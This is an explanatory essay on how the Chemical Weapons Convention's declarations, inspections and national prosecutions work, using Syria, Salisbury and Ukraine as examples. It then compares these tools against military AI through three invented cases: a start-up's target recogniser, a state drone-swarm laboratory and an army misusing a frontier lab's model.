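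### How the parts depend on each other

Suppose a Dutch company sells 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the chemical Frans van Anraat went to prison for selling, to a trader in another member state. The company has to declare its production, and both governments have to report the shipment. If the Netherlands reports 20 tonnes and the other government reports five, the OPCW can ask what happened to the rest. Its inspectors can visit the plants and compare the records with what is in the tanks, but they have to leave home searches and arrests to the police. A Dutch prosecutor may need only a false export form to bring charges, even if nobody has made mustard gas yet.

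Each part would be much weaker alone. The inspectors would not know where to go without the declarations, and companies could lie on their declarations with fairly little risk if nobody inspected their sites. National law also helps the inspectors, since the U.S. Code sets a fine of up to $25,000 a day for violations of the rules on inspections.

In Syria, the state itself cheated. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed about 1,400 people, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria declared 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026), and other countries helped remove and destroy some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of the programme. It attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma in 2018. The United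 States responded with airstrikes both times, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

The inspectors had questioned Syria's declaration since 2014, years before they could do much about it. They raised 26 issues, of which 19 were still open in March 2026. In 2018 members gave the OPCW a mandate to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its fifth report under that mandate, published in January 2026, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita in 2016. A criminal court would need stronger proof, as well as evidence of who gave the order. No Syrian prosecutor would have looked for that evidence while Assad was in power. The OPCW's main sanction was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. Members restored them in July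 2026, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026).

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, gave them tens of thousands of pages of documents and helped them find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and Syria was preparing the first court hearing for people suspected of involvement in the programme, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The authorities had arrested 18 suspects, including technical officials. Syria may therefore prosecute some of the people who built the weapons, about 13 years after the Ghouta attack, but only because its government changed.

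Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders they had asked Syria to keep safe, but the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

Russia destroyed the last of its declared stocks in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with the nerve agent Novichok, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died of it. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* blames Russia, which denies responsibility. British prosecutors have charged three Russian intelligence officers, but Russia will not hand them over. Novichok was not on the treaty's lists until the parties added it in 2019.

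In Ukraine, OPCW laboratories have confirmed that samples from the battlefield contain CS, a type of tear gas. The treaty allows police to use CS but bans its use as a weapon of war. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The OPCW has not named a culprit because its head believes that members must first give it a mandate like the one for Syria, while Britain thinks the existing mandates are enough. Until they resolve this disagreement, nobody has clear authority under the treaty to say who used the gas.

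### How military AI differs from gas

Chemical weapons can leave physical traces for a long time. In November 2025, nearly a year after Assad fell, inspectors took samples at a Syrian site that showed signs of nerve agents. Deleting an AI targeting model leaves no such residue. A country also needs tonnes of sarin to fight a war with it, but only one copy of a program. The computers used for AI are physical too, but only the large clusters that train frontier models are easy to find.

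The chemical industry was also well known before the Convention and consisted mostly of large plants with fixed addresses. American manufacturers supported the Convention partly because they wanted to keep trading with its members. Similarly, a few companies design the chips and train the largest AI models. But Ukraine alone has several hundred drone makers, some in workshops that move when Russia finds them. A permit system could cover most frontier labs within a year and still miss most people who can train a recognition model.

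The major powers gave up relatively little when they renounced gas. Soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, and the wind can blow gas back at the army that released it. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, seven years before diplomats finished the treaty. Autonomous drones are much more useful to the major powers, which would therefore want far better assurance that their rivals were complying.

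Chemical weapons were also taboo. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and most states agreed in 1925 not to use it in war. The taboo did not stop Iraq or Syria from using gas, but governments accused of doing so nearly always deny it. By contrast, companies advertise drones that find their own targets, and armies announce that they have bought them. A taboo might still develop around machines that attack people without a human choosing the targets, but it would probably not extend to software that recognises tanks.

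Syria's accession also depended on a threat of force, which the United States could make against a small country in the middle of a civil war. No country is going to use force to make the United States, China or Russia join a treaty on military AI.

### A start-up sells a target recogniser

Three invented cases show how the tools would work on military AI. They assume the law as it stood in December 2026. Where a tool doesn't exist yet, they assume a modest version of it:

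- a licence for software that picks targets;
- a ban on developing weapons that attack people without a human choosing them, or knowingly helping others to do so;
- a treaty with limits on training and with Altmann's sealed records of attacks.

Four engineers in Munich train a model on 50,000 aerial photographs, using two rented chips. It recognises vehicles and people, and one of its labels is "armed man". They sell the model file for €300,000 to a trading company in Dubai, which says it wants to monitor borders. The company passes the file to a militia in the Darfur region of Sudan. The militia connects the model to the detonators of its drones, and one drone kills 14 people at a market.

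German export law gives a prosecutor the most direct case. Software specially designed for military use needs an export licence, even if the seller sends it as a download. The prosecutor must show that the engineers exported such software without a licence. The engineers will say that they built a tool for border guards, and the label "armed man" will not disprove this, because border guards also want to know who is armed. Emails asking the engineers to make the model light enough for a drone that explodes on impact would be much better evidence of military design.

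War-crimes charges are possible too. The International Criminal Court has had jurisdiction over Darfur since the UN Security Council referred it in 2005, and German courts can try war crimes committed anywhere. In 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced a Syrian intelligence officer to life in prison for crimes against humanity. German courts can also convict a helper who saw that a crime was likely and accepted it. But if the engineers believed the story about borders, they are probably innocent of the killings.

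Inspectors looking for large training runs would not notice one that used two chips. They might learn of the model only from the drone's wreckage, if the onboard computer still held a copy.

### A state laboratory builds drone swarms

At a desert laboratory, 400 defence ministry employees are building a swarm of 200 drones that divide targets among themselves. Their country has not joined the ICC or any treaty on autonomous weapons. It buys motors and batteries in China and small computers through dealers in Hong Kong.

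The laboratory's work is legal at home, and its government would be unlikely to apply a licensing law to itself. A treaty ban would not bind the country either, but it could affect foreigners, because parties that copied Article VII would have to forbid their citizens to help. An engineer from a member state who took a job at the laboratory could face prosecution after returning home.

Export controls would mostly affect the suppliers. They could delay the swarm and make it more expensive, but too many dealers sell cheap parts for the controls to stop them all. Satellites might photograph a test of 200 drones. Other governments could then protest or improve their air defences, but they would have no right to inspect the laboratory.

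But if the swarm attacks a town across the border in an ICC member state, the Court could issue warrants for the commanders and perhaps for the head of the laboratory. They would be safe from arrest as long as they stayed in their own country and the government remained in power.

### An army breaks a frontier lab's terms

A Californian lab, working through a contractor, supplies an allied army with a general-purpose model for translation and logistics. The lab's terms forbid customers from using the model to select people as targets. An intelligence unit still gives the model thousands of intercepted phone calls and asks for a ranked list of suspected fighters. Officers spend about 20 seconds on each name before approving it. One strike kills a man on the list and seven of his relatives. He was a taxi driver whom several fighters had called for lifts.

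The army has broken a contract, which is not a crime. The officers may be guilty if they knew that many names were wrong. The lab's managers knew nothing of the list until an engineer at the contractor told them about it on 3 March. If they end the unit's access, they are unlikely to be prosecuted. Keeping the account open because the contract is up for renewal would put them at greater legal risk from any later strike, since they now know what the unit is doing.

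The assumed ban would not apply, because the model is a decision-support system and a human approved every strike. The sealed records would show a genuine approval each time. The most useful evidence is the lab's log of what the unit asked the model, if the contractor's network allowed the lab to keep one.

### The three cases side by side

| Case and tool | Who is reached | When | By whom | What someone must prove | How it fails |
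|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: criminal law | Engineers and militia commanders | After the attack | German courts or the ICC | Engineers knew or accepted that the militia would attack civilians | They believed the cover story |
| Start-up: licensing | Engineers | Before the sale | Licensing authority | They sold targeting software without a licence | They never apply, and nobody reports them |
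| Start-up: development ban | Engineers | From the start of training | German prosecutors | They built part of a banned weapon or knowingly helped someone build one | The recogniser has peaceful uses |
| Start-up: export controls | Engineers, perhaps the trader | When they send the file | German customs and prosecutors | They exported military software without a licence | Customs officers cannot see a download |
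| Start-up: verification | Nobody, at least before the attack | After the attack, if at all | Investigators with access to the wreckage | The file came from the start-up | Two chips are too few to notice |
| State laboratory: criminal law | Commanders, perhaps the laboratory's head | After an attack on an ICC member | ICC | They intended to attack civilians | Suspects stay at home |
| State laboratory: licensing | Nobody | Never | Its own government | Nothing | The government exempts itself |
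| State laboratory: development ban | Foreign engineers | When they help | Courts in their home countries | They knew what they were building | The laboratory trains its own staff |
| State laboratory: export controls | Suppliers and middlemen | Before delivery | Exporting states | They knew who the buyer was | Parts are cheap, and dealers are numerous |
| State laboratory: verification | The government, through outside pressure | During large tests | Foreign intelligence services | The drones choose targets themselves | Nobody has a right to inspect |
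| Frontier lab: criminal law | Officers, and managers who ignore a warning | After the strike | The army's own courts, American courts or the ICC | What each person knew | Nobody knew enough |
| Frontier lab: licensing | Lab and contractor | Before the sale and during use | Regulator | They broke a condition, such as keeping logs | The work is on a classified network |
| Frontier lab: development ban | Nobody, unless the ban covers the model itself | Before training | Regulator or court | The model has a banned ability | A human approves each target |
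| Frontier lab: export controls | Lab and its engineers | Before they help the army | US Commerce or State Department | They gave controlled help without a licence | Ordinary online access usually needs no licence |
| Frontier lab: verification | Army | After the strike | Treaty inspectors | No human approved the attack | A human did |

### Entries open to dispute

The entry for export controls on the start-up gives an optimistic timing. The engineers commit the offence when they send the file, but the authorities may find out only when someone examines a crashed drone in Darfur. In that case, the law would punish the engineers without having protected anyone at the market. A bank might stop the payment earlier if it questioned why a four-person company was receiving €300,000 from Dubai, but many honest software companies receive such payments.

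Lawyers could also argue over whether the start-up broke the development ban, because the engineers made a component and the militia turned it into a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by treating a weapon's ingredients, called precursors, much like the finished poison if someone intends them for a forbidden purpose. Lawmakers could do the same for software. But a court would have to infer the purpose from emails, labels and the choice of customer, so the rule would work best against engineers who had put their purpose in writing.

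A trade rule might still put pressure on the government behind the drone laboratory. Members of the chemical treaty may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside it, which gives those states a reason to join. States in a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise refuse to sell drone parts to countries that stayed out. The chemical rule works because nearly every country with a large chemical industry is a member. China makes most of the world's small drone motors and batteries, so a similar rule would have little effect unless China joined. Refusing to sell advanced chips would give members more influence, but the laboratory's drones can work without them.

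Whether the frontier lab needs an export licence is also debatable. Using a model over the internet normally doesn't require one, but the State Department requires a licence for "defense services", which include helping foreigners to use or modify weapons and other military equipment. If the lab's engineers adjusted the model to rank suspected fighters, officials could argue that they had provided such a service, whereas fixing the login page would almost certainly not count. Here the allied unit did the work itself, so the lab probably doesn't need a licence.

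The verification entry for the frontier lab depends on how the treaty defines human control. Spending 20 seconds on each name would comply with a rule that requires only human approval, but if officers had to check each name against other evidence, the time stamps would help prove a violation. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the CCW drafts could be read either way, though the drafts would first have to cover decision-support systems like this one.

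A licence would be harder to enforce if the customer were the American army instead of an ally. An American regulator could require the lab to record what an allied army did with the model, and could stop the sale if that army refused. It would have much less power over the Pentagon, unless Congress made the records compulsory for every supplier and gave its own investigators access to them.
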